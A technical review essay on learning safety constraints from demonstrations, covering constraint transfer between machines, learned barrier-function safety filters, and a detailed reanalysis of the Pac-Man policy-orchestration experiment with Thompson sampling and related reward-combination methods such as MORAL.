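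In the other direction, Qadri and colleagues expect no loss if the first machine is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, but needless caution if it is only moderately agile and the second machine is clumsy. Their own lemma suggests that this is too pessimistic. If the first machine can do everything the second can, its tube lies between the failure set and the second machine's tube. The second machine has to stay out of its own tube anyway, so forbidding part of that tube does not make it more cautious. The two-car example supports this, since retraining the weak car under the strong car's rule gives exactly 50 m.

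This also fits the successful transfer from the Ant robot that Anwar and colleagues reported, since they trained a new policy for each new robot instead of using the old constraint as a last-moment check.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this just returns the strong car's rule, because its tube lies inside the weak car's. Another machine helps only if it can escape from somewhere the others can't. A car with poor brakes that swerves well would help, because the combined rule would forbid only the states from which neither braking nor swerving works.

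A designer can also restrict what the rule may depend on. If it can depend on distance but not speed, and the recorded cars pull up right behind an obstacle, then every distance is allowed and the rule can forbid only contact. That rule works for any car, but it doesn't mark any state before the crash as unsafe. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the machine, provided the new machine can match the expert's behavior in those features. In a related approach, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it infers into a task reward and a separate penalty that doesn't depend on the task, so that a robot can learn from demonstrations with one object and then handle others that move differently.

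### What the larger set is good for

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 24 m from an obstacle, will hit it two seconds later at 4 m/s even with full braking at 8 m/s². A learner penalized only for collisions has to work out which earlier decision caused the crash. If the penalty covers the whole tube, meaning every state from which a crash is unavoidable, the learner is penalized as soon as it makes the mistake. Qadri and colleagues argue that knowing the tube should reduce the number of samples needed to find a good safe policy, though they didn't measure this. They compare the tube to a value function, which makes a good policy easier to find than a reward function does but is harder to reuse on another problem.

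The tube is also what a safety filter needs. A safety filter lets an ordinary controller drive and changes its actions only when they would lead to trouble. Many filters use a control barrier function, B, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter chooses the action closest to the controller's own choice that satisfies

Ḃ + αB ≥ 0

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and α is a positive number. Far from the edge, B may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all.

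For the car with strong brakes, B = d − v²/16 works. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 45 m from the obstacle, at least 4 m/s² at 35 m and 8 m/s² at 25 m. In the car with weak brakes, the same filter wouldn't require braking until 45 m, but that car needs 50 m to stop. Formally, B isn't a barrier function for the second car, because the definition requires an available action that satisfies the inequality, and this car has none when B = 0.

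Yang and Sibai train such a filter from demonstrations in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, citing Qadri and colleagues' theorem as the reason that an ideal constraint learner would label every state correctly. They need the machine's dynamics and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. Their procedure repeats four steps:

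1. Run the reference controller from random starting points, and label each state it reaches as safe or unsafe with the current constraint network.
2. Train a barrier function on those labels.
3. Run the reference controller again with the filter switched on.
4. Update the constraint network to separate these runs from the expert's.

The table compares their filter with one trained on the same data with the true safety labels. Numbers are percentages of runs.

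| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Successes, learned labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car-like robot, square obstacle | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor above the ground | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai call the results comparable to those with true labels. That is fair for the pendulum but not for the quadrotor, which crashed eleven times as often with their filter. It still crashed far less often than with two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, which led to crashes in 66% and 75% of runs. Part of the gap with true labels comes from a shortcut they took to save time. They trained the barrier function only in the last round and used a coarse search over actions before that. Without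 the shortcut, the quadrotor's collisions fell to 9.3%, and training took about 25% longer.

Thin coverage is a problem here too. The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle, but the network also marked distant areas as forbidden because the expert had stayed near the obstacle. The results are also highly sensitive to the cutoff, the network value above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the task, and recommend choosing one by testing on validation data. Someone must therefore be able to recognize a collision, even though the method is meant to avoid specifying one.

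In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one robot watches another's safety-filtered actions and infers the constraint that shaped them, so that the two can coordinate without a communication channel. The paper gives conditions under which the inference converges and reports tests on four-legged robots.

### Moving the rule to another task

Demonstrations of more tasks rule out inferred constraints that don't exist. If one task's demonstrations visit a random 5% of the safe states, 20 such tasks leave about 36% unvisited and 100 tasks leave under 1%. This is how the multi-task game narrows the constraint, and Qadri and colleagues' theorem still holds if the tasks together cover the safe region. Choosing tasks actively, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, should reduce the number needed. That paper reports tests on a simulated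 quadcopter and a real seven-joint robot arm. But every safe demonstration on a machine avoids that machine's backward reachable tube, so extra tasks can't shrink the inferred set any further than the tube.

Unlike the multi-task game, the method of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* does not require the task rewards. They assume that the demonstrators share a set of budgets, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. As with Abbeel and Ng's rewards, a policy's cost then depends only on its feature totals. A mixture that chooses at random which of several safe policies to follow is also safe, so any policy whose feature totals match those of a mixture of the demonstrators' policies is safe.

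For example, suppose the features are minutes above the speed limit and minutes spent following too closely. One driver's trips average 4 and 0, another's 0 and 4, and a third's 0 and 0. A new policy with 2 minutes of each matches an even mixture of the first two drivers, so it is safe. A policy with 3 minutes of each matches no mixture of the three. It would be safe if each habit had its own limit of 4 minutes but unsafe if the limit were 4 minutes in total, and the drivers' behavior is consistent with both. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the mixtures, some set of rewards and limits makes all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe, so no method could guarantee the safety of more policies without further assumptions.

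Each flat side of the set of mixtures is a linear limit on the feature totals, so an ordinary constrained solver can maximize any new reward within those limits. The limits apply to the totals that a policy produces on the machine it runs on, so unlike a map of forbidden states, they don't have the old machine's stopping distance built in.

The guarantee depends on the cost being a weighted sum of the features. If the features count minutes of speeding and minutes of following closely, a policy with two minutes of each could do both at the same time, even though no demonstrator ever did. If the danger lies in doing both at once, the cost isn't a weighted sum of these features, and the guarantee fails.

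Lindner and colleagues also prove that a shared penalty can't always replace the budgets. Suppose drivers may speed on at most one trip in ten, and speeding is worth 2 points to some of them and 20 to others. An agent that maximizes reward minus penalty will speed on exactly one trip in ten only if the penalty equals the value of speeding, which is 2 for the first group and 20 for the second. Even then, the agent would do just as well by speeding on every trip.

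In tests on 10-by-10 grids, some cells gave a reward and others had a limit on visits. The method stayed safe when the rewards were moved, and when the grid was changed from one with 20% random actions to one with none. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies. An idealized imitator, which picked the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, was safe in the original grid but broke the visit limits when the random actions were removed.

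Lindner and colleagues then used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. They inferred constraints from left and right turns and tested them on going straight. They also inferred constraints among defensive drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. Every policy their solver found within the inferred constraints was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. IRL agents mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances, and their violations rose sharply on the new task. Lindner and colleagues think this is because the penalty was no longer the right size.

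When the solver found no policy within the limits, the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. This was more likely when the permitted set was small because there were few demonstrations. Anyone who reuses a cautious constraint needs a fallback for such failures, but stopping isn't always safe, for example in a highway lane.

### Constraints in ordinary language

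A rule such as "don't hit the obstacle" describes the failure set, and each machine could work out its own stopping distance from it. Researchers have recently tried to infer readable rules for language agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment, but they have yet to show this kind of transfer. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes a framework for inferring rules from good and bad examples. Its main experiment, however, learns a table of violation probabilities for each move in a 5-by-5 grid instead of a written rule. After the researchers added a second danger zone, violations rose from 0.83 to 1.52 per episode, although training continued with new demonstrations that included the new zone. A version built on a small language model had no violations before or after the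 change, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time. The same model with a hand-written constraint reached it 90% of the time, with few violations.

Other systems write readable rules, but for different purposes. In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model reads an agent's complete runs and proposes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The rules are meant to reduce wasted effort, and the system deletes any rule that the agent tries to break too often. This makes sense for efficiency, but it would remove prohibitions on the acts the agent is most inclined to try. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to infer hidden rules for another and reports average gains of 14 to 19 points on five text-based tasks. The inferring model learns from the agent's own attempts instead of demonstrations,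 so the agent may have to break a rule to discover it. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a reward function as program code from expert runs. An engineer could read the code before moving it to another machine and look for a stopping distance that suits only the old one.

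## Building the switch: the Pac-Man experiment

After inferring a constraint, an engineer still has to build an agent that respects it while doing its own job. For Pac-Man, Noothigattu and colleagues did this in five steps: the reward policy, the demonstrations, IRL, the constraint policy and the orchestrator. The shorter 2019 version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, is an extended abstract of an article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* and reports the same experiment with the same numbers.

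### The game and the reward policy

Eating a dot earns 10 points, eating all the dots wins the game and earns another 500, and the player loses 1 point at every step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. The maze also contains two capsules. After Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts are scared for 40 frames. They move at half speed, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the center of the maze and is no longer scared.

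The maze has 97 dots and two ghosts, so a player can eat at most four ghosts, two per capsule. A game takes more than 100 steps, which gives a ceiling on the score:

97 × 10 + 500 + 4 × 200 − 100 = 2,170

Without eating ghosts, the ceiling is 1,370. For a perfect player, the prohibition therefore costs 800 points, over a third of the total.

To train the reward policy π_R, Noothigattu and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each move. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects after making move a in state s. A table of all Pac-Man states would be enormous, so they approximate Q as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the move eats a dot, how far away the nearest dot is, and how close the nearest scared and unscared ghosts are. After each move, the algorithm compares its estimate with what happened:

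difference = [reward + γ × the best Q in the next state] − Q(s, a)

It then changes each weight in proportion to this difference and to the feature's value. For example, if a move has an estimated value of 4 and earns 9 points (a dot minus the cost of the step), and the best next move has an estimated value of 10, then with γ = 0.9 the difference is 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. If the learning rate is 0.1 and "eats a dot" has the value 1, the weight on that feature goes up by 1.4. During training, the agent also makes occasional random moves to try options it currently considers poor.

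Over 100 games, π_R averaged 1,675.86 points, or 77% of the ceiling. Its best score was 2,144, which is possible only if it ate all four ghosts and finished in 126 steps.

### Synthetic demonstrations

Noothigattu and colleagues got the demonstrations from another policy, which they trained on the game's score with an added penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, they replaced 3% of its moves with random ones, or at least three moves in a typical game. They recorded 100 games this way.

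The demonstrations came from a player trained on the exact rule, but some press coverage wrongly reported that they came from people. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter* describes the input as "human-controlled gaming sessions" in which the players tried to avoid the ghosts. The researchers say they would have preferred human demonstrations, and that in a real application nobody could train such a player because nobody would have the exact rule.

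With a synthetic player, the researchers know the rule and can check whether the method recovers it. But this player was also trained on the game's full scoring system, so it plays well apart from its random moves. The experiment therefore doesn't test one of the reasons for having a second policy, which is that people may be good at showing what to avoid but bad at the task itself.

### What IRL recovered

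For the IRL step, Noothigattu and colleagues used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with four features: the number of dots eaten in a step, whether the step wins the game, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether it loses the game. As a check, they first ran it on 100 games played by π_R, where it should recover the game's own scoring. They then ran it on the 100 ghost-avoiding games.

The researchers rescaled the weights from the ghost-avoiding games so that their absolute values add up to roughly 1,210, the total for the game's own scoring. Every column in the table is rescaled the same way so that the weights can be compared. The ghost weight in the fourth column assumes that the penalty of 1,000 is on top of the 200 points.

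| Event | Game's own scoring | Learned from π_R's games | Reward behind the demonstrations | Learned from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 334 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −535 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 | −334 | −225 |

The signs are all correct, and the large negative weight on ghosts is the inferred constraint. The sizes are much less accurate. In the game's scoring a ghost is worth 20 dots, but the weights learned from π_R's games make it worth 116. Noothigattu and colleagues say the best way to play is almost the same under these weights as under the true ones, which may well be true. Many rewards produce the same play, as the first section explained, so good play is weak evidence that the individual weights are accurate.

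The weights learned from the demonstrations also exaggerate the penalty for eating a ghost. Eating one was as bad as missing 80 dots for the demonstrator, but the learned reward makes it as bad as missing 342, and the maze has only 97. This makes no difference in ordinary play, because nothing else in the game is worth as much as avoiding the penalty.

The demonstrator and a policy trained on the learned reward should act differently if Pac-Man has to choose between eating a ghost and losing the game. For the demonstrator, losing reduces the total reward by at least 1,000 points (the 500-point penalty and the missed 500-point bonus) and eating a ghost reduces it by 800, so the demonstrator should eat the ghost. Under the learned reward, losing reduces the total by at most about 540 points, even with every dot still on the board, and eating a ghost reduces it by 930, so the policy should prefer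 to lose. The demonstrations contain almost no evidence about this choice because both ghosts become scared at the same moment, so Pac-Man can be caught between a scared ghost and a dangerous one only after eating a ghost.

The feature list makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the features because the game's score depends on them, so the learner started with a feature for what it had to learn to avoid. The list also leaves out the 1-point penalty for each step, so the learned reward gives the agent no reason to hurry except that later rewards count for less.

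### The constraint policy

Training on the learned reward produced the constraint policy π_C. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or three ghosts in total.

Three ghosts may be close to the minimum. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), a paper on writing obligations as logic programs, tests its method on the same ghost-sparing version of Pac-Man and describes two ways Pac-Man can eat a ghost by accident. If Pac-Man and a ghost approach a capsule from perpendicular directions, Pac-Man eats the capsule and then immediately the ghost. Pac-Man can also be trapped between two scared ghosts. Even with a supervisor checking its moves against a hand-written rule, the agent in that paper ate 0.031 ghosts per game over 1,000 games. With an earlier supervisor of the same kind, the figure was 0.043. The agents were trained separately, so the numbers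 may not be strictly comparable, but a rule learned from examples seems to have worked about as well as a written one.

The policy π_C also plays well, averaging 93% of the 1,370 points available to a player that eats no ghosts. That leaves about 100 points for the orchestrator to add without breaking the rule, and it may not be able to add even that many. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, the agent ate around two ghosts per game when the constraint had little weight, which is when it should behave like π_R. If π_R also eats about two, ghosts account for about 400 of its 1,676 points, and the remaining 1,276 or so are nearly the same as π_C's score. In that case, π_R would be better than π_C only at eating ghosts.

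### How the orchestrator chooses

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit algorithm. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns the reward of only the chosen arm. The player has to balance trying uncertain arms against using the one that has given the best rewards so far. In the contextual version, the player sees features of the situation before each choice, which may affect which arm is best. For the Pac-Man agent, the arms are π_R and π_C.

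Noothigattu and colleagues use contextual Thompson sampling, which Agrawal and Goyal (2012) analyzed in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*. The underlying idea, which dates to 1933, is to play each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given what the player has seen. The easy way to do this is to keep a probability distribution over each arm's payoff, draw one random value from each distribution, and play the arm with the highest value. An arm that has done badly many times is rarely played, but an arm with few trials has a wide distribution and is still played sometimes.

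The algorithm assumes that the expected payoff of arm k is a weighted sum of the context features, μ_k · c, where c is the context and μ_k is a list of unknown weights. For each arm it keeps two running totals:

B_k = I + the sum of c cᵀ over the steps when arm k played

f_k = the sum of c × payoff over the same steps

The matrix B_k records how much experience the arm has with each kind of context, and it starts as the identity matrix I. The best estimate of the weights is μ̂_k = B_k⁻¹ f_k. The algorithm draws random weights from a normal distribution with mean μ̂_k and covariance v²B_k⁻¹. The constant v sets how much the algorithm explores, and the distribution narrows as B_k grows.

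The context has only two features, a constant 1 and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. In each training step, the orchestrator does the following:

1. Read the context of the current state.
2. Draw random weights for each of the two policies from its current distribution.
3. Multiply each policy's weights by the context, and choose the policy with the higher total.
4. Make the move that this policy recommends.
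5. Observe the game's reward for the move, the learned constraint reward for the move, and the next state.
6. Combine these into one payoff, using λ.
7. Update the totals for the chosen policy only.

An invented example illustrates steps 2 to 7. Pac-Man is 2 squares from a scared ghost, the orchestrator has no experience yet, and the random draw selects π_R, which gets a payoff of −5. The estimated weights for π_R become −0.83 for the constant and −1.67 per square of distance, which predicts a payoff of −4.2 at this distance. The prediction isn't −5 because the estimate started at zero, and one observation moves it only part of the way to −5.

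At 10 squares, where the orchestrator has no experience, the same weights predict −17.5. The orchestrator's uncertainty there is nearly six times as large, so π_R can still get the higher sampled payoff. If π_R is chosen and earns +5, the weights become −2.8 and +0.70, so the predicted payoff is negative within 4 squares of a scared ghost and positive beyond that. If π_C always earns about zero, the orchestrator will now tend to choose π_C near scared ghosts and π_R farther away.

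Agrawal and Goyal prove a limit on regret, the total difference between the expected payoff of the best arm at each step and that of the arm played. With d features and T steps, regret grows no faster than about d^(3/2) × √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the limit on total regret and halves the limit on average regret per step. The proof requires the expected payoff to be a weighted sum of the features, but the payoffs don't have to follow a bell curve.

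The Pac-Man orchestrator probably violates that condition, because the payoff of a move depends on the positions of the walls, the dots and both ghosts, and a linear function of the distance to one ghost can't capture all of that. Regret also compares only the payoffs available at each step. The guarantee allows the next context to depend on earlier choices, but regret doesn't count a choice as a mistake for leading to worse situations later. A bandit algorithm that received only immediate rewards would give the same credit for a dot at a safe junction as for one in a dead end with a ghost behind. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore changed the payoff.

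### The training signal

Their payoff in step 6, for moving from state s to state s′, is

payoff = λ × [r^C + γV^C(s′)] + (1 − λ) × [r^R + γV^R(s′)]

Here r^R is the game's reward for the move and r^C is the reward that IRL learned from the demonstrations. V^R(s′) is the value of the next state if π_R plays from there on, and V^C(s′) is its value if π_C does. Each value therefore assumes that one policy keeps control, but the agent switches between the two. A later section covers the consequences.

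The immediate rewards alone show how λ works. Suppose a scared ghost is on the next square. The policy π_R eats it, which gives a game reward of 199 (200 for the ghost minus 1 for the step) and a constraint reward of −930. The policy π_C steps onto an empty square, which gives a game reward of −1 and a constraint reward of 0.

| λ | Payoff for eating the ghost | Payoff for stepping away |
|---|---|---|
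| 0.1 | 86 | −0.9 |
| 0.4 | −253 | −0.6 |

With λ = 0.1, the orchestrator learns to let π_R act here, and with λ = 0.4 it learns to use π_C.

The full formula has a simple interpretation. On average, r^R + γV^R(s′) is Q^R(s, a), the total game reward from making the move and then following π_R. The payoff is therefore, on average, λQ^C + (1 − λ)Q^R for the chosen move, if the value estimates are exact. When λ is 0, only Q^R counts, and π_R always picks the move with the highest Q^R, so the orchestrator has no reason to choose π_C. When λ is 1, it has no reason to choose π_R. In between, it favors π_C's move when

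λ × (constraint value lost by π_R's move) > (1 − λ) × (game value lost by π_C's move)

When both policies recommend the same move, neither side loses anything, and it doesn't matter which one the orchestrator chooses.

### What happened as λ changed

Noothigattu and colleagues trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ and tested each one on another 100 games. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. The researchers plot the average scores and ghost counts as curves.

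*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* gives a different figure for when the constraint has enough weight. It says the number of ghosts "did decrease to one" and calls this similar to its own results. Those results are about 0.03 ghosts per game, so "one" is probably a slip. The original description, almost none, fits better with the 0.03 that π_C achieves alone.

For moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use π_R at the start of the game, switch to π_C as soon as Pac-Man ate a capsule, return to π_R when the ghosts were no longer scared, and do the same with the other capsule. Noothigattu and colleagues call this intuitive because the agent can break the rule only while a ghost is scared and can pursue reward freely the rest of the time. They also made a video of an agent trained with λ = 0.4 that plays this way.

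The pattern makes sense, but much of it follows from the context the researchers chose. That context omits how many dots remain, where the capsules are, and how close the dangerous ghosts are. The difference between the two policies' predicted payoffs is a linear function of the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so it crosses zero at most once. Once training has settled, the orchestrator can therefore only use the same policy at every distance, use π_C below some distance and π_R above it, or do the reverse.

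Training determined which policy goes on which side of the line and where the line falls, but not that scared ghosts were the thing to watch. The result also depends on the context's value when no ghost is scared, which Noothigattu and colleagues don't specify. To produce the reported pattern, that value has to be on the opposite side of the line from every distance that occurs while a ghost is scared. Zero or a very large number would work. If the value were 5, the context would be the same for a maze without scared ghosts as for one with a scared ghost five squares away.

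### Where the threshold should fall

Noothigattu and colleagues measured the threshold but didn't calculate where it should be. The weights they print are enough for a rough estimate, though this calculation and the ones that follow are not theirs. If only the immediate rewards count, eating a ghost gains 200 points in the game and loses 930 on the constraint side. The two sides balance when

(1 − λ) × 200 = λ × 930

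λ = 200 / 1,130 ≈ 0.18

An agent with λ = 0.2 should therefore spare the ghosts, but in the experiment it ate many of them. The balance point would be between 0.215 and 0.22 if a ghost were worth about 255 to 262 points instead of 200, or if the penalty were about 709 to 730 instead of 930.

The extra 55 to 62 points could come from other points the agent loses while π_C is in control. The orchestrator's input is the distance to a ghost, not whether the next move will eat one, so in practice π_C controls most of a 40-frame scared period. Suppose π_R would eat one ghost in that time, which matches the figure of around two per game. If π_C also earned about 1.5 fewer points per step than π_R from everything else, that would account for the extra points. But a shortfall of that size would add up to well over 100 points per game, and the two policies seem to score about equally apart from ghosts.

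Accurate next-state values would be unlikely to explain the gap, because they would push the threshold the other way. V^R includes the points π_R would get by catching the ghost a few steps later, so stepping away now appears to lose much less than 200 points. But the values are inaccurate because they come from a weighted sum of a few features, and the orchestrator then fits a straight line to them from 100 games. Such errors could move the threshold in either direction.

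The scale of the learned weights could also explain why the threshold is off. Noothigattu and colleagues say that they scaled these weights to have a "similar" total size to the game's own. If the total was about a quarter smaller than 1,210, the threshold would be right, but "similar" would then be a loose description.

The closest match comes from a different formula. If the program added λ times the constraint reward to the full game reward, without multiplying the game reward by 1 − λ, the balance point would be

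λ = 200 / 930 ≈ 0.2151

which is just inside the observed range. This contradicts the printed formula, and also the statement that the orchestrator would always play π_C at λ = 1, since the game reward would then still count in full. The match may be a coincidence, because it ignores the next-state values just as the first estimate does. Someone could settle the question by running the original code and recording the two parts of the payoff separately.

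The value 0.22 depends on the scale of the learned weights, so it doesn't apply to constraints in general. If the researchers had doubled the learned weights, the immediate-reward estimate would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.10, even though the agent would have learned the same thing from the demonstrations. A user therefore can't choose λ just by deciding how much the rule matters relative to the score. The user has to train agents at several values of λ and count the violations, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, or find another way to set it. The researchers suggest that future work could try to learn λ from the demonstrations.

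The change is also abrupt because every ghost in the game is worth the same 200 points and carries the same penalty, so a λ that makes one ghost not worth eating does so for all of them. If ghosts were instead worth 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 points and the context included this value, the estimated thresholds above which the agent would spare them would be λ = 0.18, 0.30, 0.46 and 0.63. An agent with λ = 0.4, like the one in the video, would then spare the 200- and 400-point ghosts and eat those worth more than 620 points. In the actual game, the same agent appears to follow a strict prohibition because it never meets a ghost worth enough to eat.

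### What an observer can learn from the switch

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted switching to make their agent's behavior interpretable. An observer can see which policy is in control and, if the orchestrator is interpretable, why it was chosen. The researchers contrast their agent with an earlier system by Wu and Lin, which also adds ethical behavior learned from examples to a reinforcement learning agent but keeps only one policy, so there is no switching to observe.

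The Pac-Man orchestrator meets this standard. It has four learned weights, two for each policy, and an engineer can turn them into a rule such as "use π_C when a scared ghost is within a certain distance" and predict when the agent will switch in a maze it hasn't played yet. With an orchestrator that used fifty features or a neural network, an engineer could still see which policy was in control, but the reason would be much harder to state. The small context makes the orchestrator easy to interpret but limits what it can respond to, so adding features to handle a harder task makes it less interpretable.

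The two policies often agree, which also limits what we can learn from knowing which one is in control. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with dots ahead and no ghosts nearby, both will probably eat the next dot. We therefore can't tell from a record that π_R was in control for 80% of a game whether π_C would have done anything differently. A more useful log would contain both recommended moves at every step and flag the steps where they differ, since the orchestrator's choice affected the game only at those steps. Both policies are already running, so this would require almost no extra computation.

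The log would also help engineers diagnose the remaining violations. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, an engineer could check which policy was in control. If it was π_R, and π_C would have avoided the ghost, the switch is at fault. If it was π_C, the fault is in that policy. A single policy trained on the combined rewards doesn't allow this check. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test whether watching the switches helps people predict the agent's behavior or find its errors, so the benefit is plausible for this small system but unmeasured.

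## Other ways to combine learned constraints with task reward

The Pac-Man agent combines the task reward and the inferred constraint only at the end, when the orchestrator chooses between two trained policies. A designer can also combine them earlier, either in the demonstrations, in the reward, or while training a single policy under the constraint.

| Where the merging happens | What it needs | What an observer can see | What speaks against it |
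|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | Runs of π_R to add to the demonstrations, then IRL and training on the mixture | The weights of one inferred reward | IRL has to recover a task reward that the designer already knows, and the added runs break the rule |
| In the reward | Both rewards, a weight, and a training run for each weight | The combined price of a violation | A price that is high enough on one task may be too low on another |
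| In one policy trained under the constraint | A separate cost function, a budget and a constrained solver | The cost, the budget and how often the policy exceeds it | Each new task or budget needs new training |
| Between finished policies | Two trained policies and a rule for combining them | Which policy acts, or how much each contributes | Nobody has trained the combination as a whole |

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two alternatives to their method, merging in the data and merging in the reward, and say that both could use a weight like λ. They didn't test these, so their experiment doesn't show whether switching plays better than either, though their published numbers allow some estimates.

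To combine the two objectives in the data, a designer would record games played by π_R, add them to the ghost-avoiding games and run IRL on the mixture. If π_R eats about two ghosts per game and the mixture has equal numbers of each kind of game, the average is one ghost per game. Abbeel and Ng's coin-toss mixture can match that average, but a single policy trained on one set of inferred weights will tend to eat either nearly every ghost it can catch or almost none, because every ghost has the same weight. IRL also adds errors to a score that the designer knew exactly, as happened with the distorted weights inferred from π_R's games.

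A designer could combine the two rewards by training one policy on λ times the learned reward plus 1 − λ times the game's score. With λ = 0.4 and the published weights, a dot is worth about 7 points, winning 321, losing −390 and eating a ghost −252. In ordinary play this policy should spare the ghosts, as the switching agent does. The two agents should differ when Pac-Man must either eat a ghost or lose the game. Losing lowers the single policy's total by at least 711 points, including the missed bonus for winning, so it should eat the ghost, as the demonstrator would. The switching agent should lose instead, because π_C is in control whenever a ghost is scared, and losing is the better choice under π_C's reward.

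Training a single policy under the constraint lets the designer set a limit on violations instead of choosing λ, and training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet that limit. A limit of 0.03 ghosts eaten per game means the same thing at any scale of the learned reward, whereas the effect of λ = 0.22 depends on that scale. But the method needs a penalty for eating ghosts that is separate from the rest of the reward, and the Pac-Man system infers one reward for everything. A designer could pick out the ghost weight by hand, but would first have to recognize that the demonstrations were about ghosts.

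### Asking questions to set the weights

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, merge in the reward and let a person's answers set the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Infer a separate reward from each demonstrator's runs, and add the task reward to the list.
2. Treat all non-negative weights on these rewards, up to a fixed overall size, as equally plausible.
3. Train a policy on the weighted sum, using the average of the plausible weights.
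4. Show a person two of the policy's runs, ask which is better, and update the probabilities of the weights.
5. Return to step 3.

The method assumes that a person with weights w prefers run A to run B with probability

e^(w · r(A)) / (e^(w · r(A)) + e^(w · r(B)))

where r(A) lists the total of each reward in run A. Suppose only two settings are possible, weights of 0.2 on the task and 0.8 on helping people, or the reverse. Run A earns 1 for the task and 3 for helping, and run B earns 3 and 1. A person who cares mostly about helping would prefer A with probability 77%, and a person who cares mostly about the task would do so with probability 23%. If the person chooses A, the first setting therefore becomes 77% likely, and the average weight on helping rises from 0.5 to 0.66. A second identical answer raises it to 0.75.

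To ask fewer questions, the method looks for a pair of runs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining possible weights. It also divides each learned reward by the total that an imitator of that demonstrator earns. Without this step, one answer could eliminate most of the weights if a reward had very large values.

The first test is set in a burning room on a 6-by-6 grid. Six lost people need help, and the agent earns 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner. The task reward gives nothing for helping them, so the agent learns about helping from 50 demonstrations by a policy trained only to save people. A program answers the questions by preferring the run that saves more people, and it breaks ties by time at the extinguisher.

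After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. After only 10 questions, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time on the fire. A well-known method that learns its whole reward from comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher after 1,000 questions. Peschl and colleagues gave this method more questions to compensate for its having neither the task reward nor the demonstrations.

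The program always puts people before the fire, which fixed weights can't do in every situation. The weights are enough here because reaching anyone on such a small grid takes only a few steps. On a much larger grid, where a rescue might take hundreds of steps, the same weights could make it worth leaving someone behind.

The second test uses a 16-by-16 grid with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has 50 steps, so it can't do everything. One set of demonstrations shows helping and another shows cleaning, and both avoid the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, using 25 questions for each ratio. Most of the policies came close to the requested ratio. The policies broke more vases when deliveries had a higher weight, because the delivery reward doesn't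 penalize breaking them.

The researchers also tried answers that always favored the run with more broken vases. Even without the delivery reward, the number of broken vases still fell during training. Both learned rewards discourage breaking vases and no weight can be negative, so no answer could turn the penalty into a reward. This protection requires every reward being combined to induce safe behavior. In Pac-Man, the game's score rewards eating ghosts, so wrong answers could still push the agent toward eating them.

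A program's answers are more consistent than a person's. When 10% of the answers were random, the policies moved sharply away from the requested ratios, though adding more noise had less effect. Well-chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. Peschl and colleagues say that combining rewards can yield policies that no other policy beats on every objective, but loses the interpretability that switching provides.

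### Putting reward and safety in one value

SafeQIL, the algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros, combines reward and safety without inferring an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates φ(s), the probability that state s comes from the demonstrations. The reward for a step is then

φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s)

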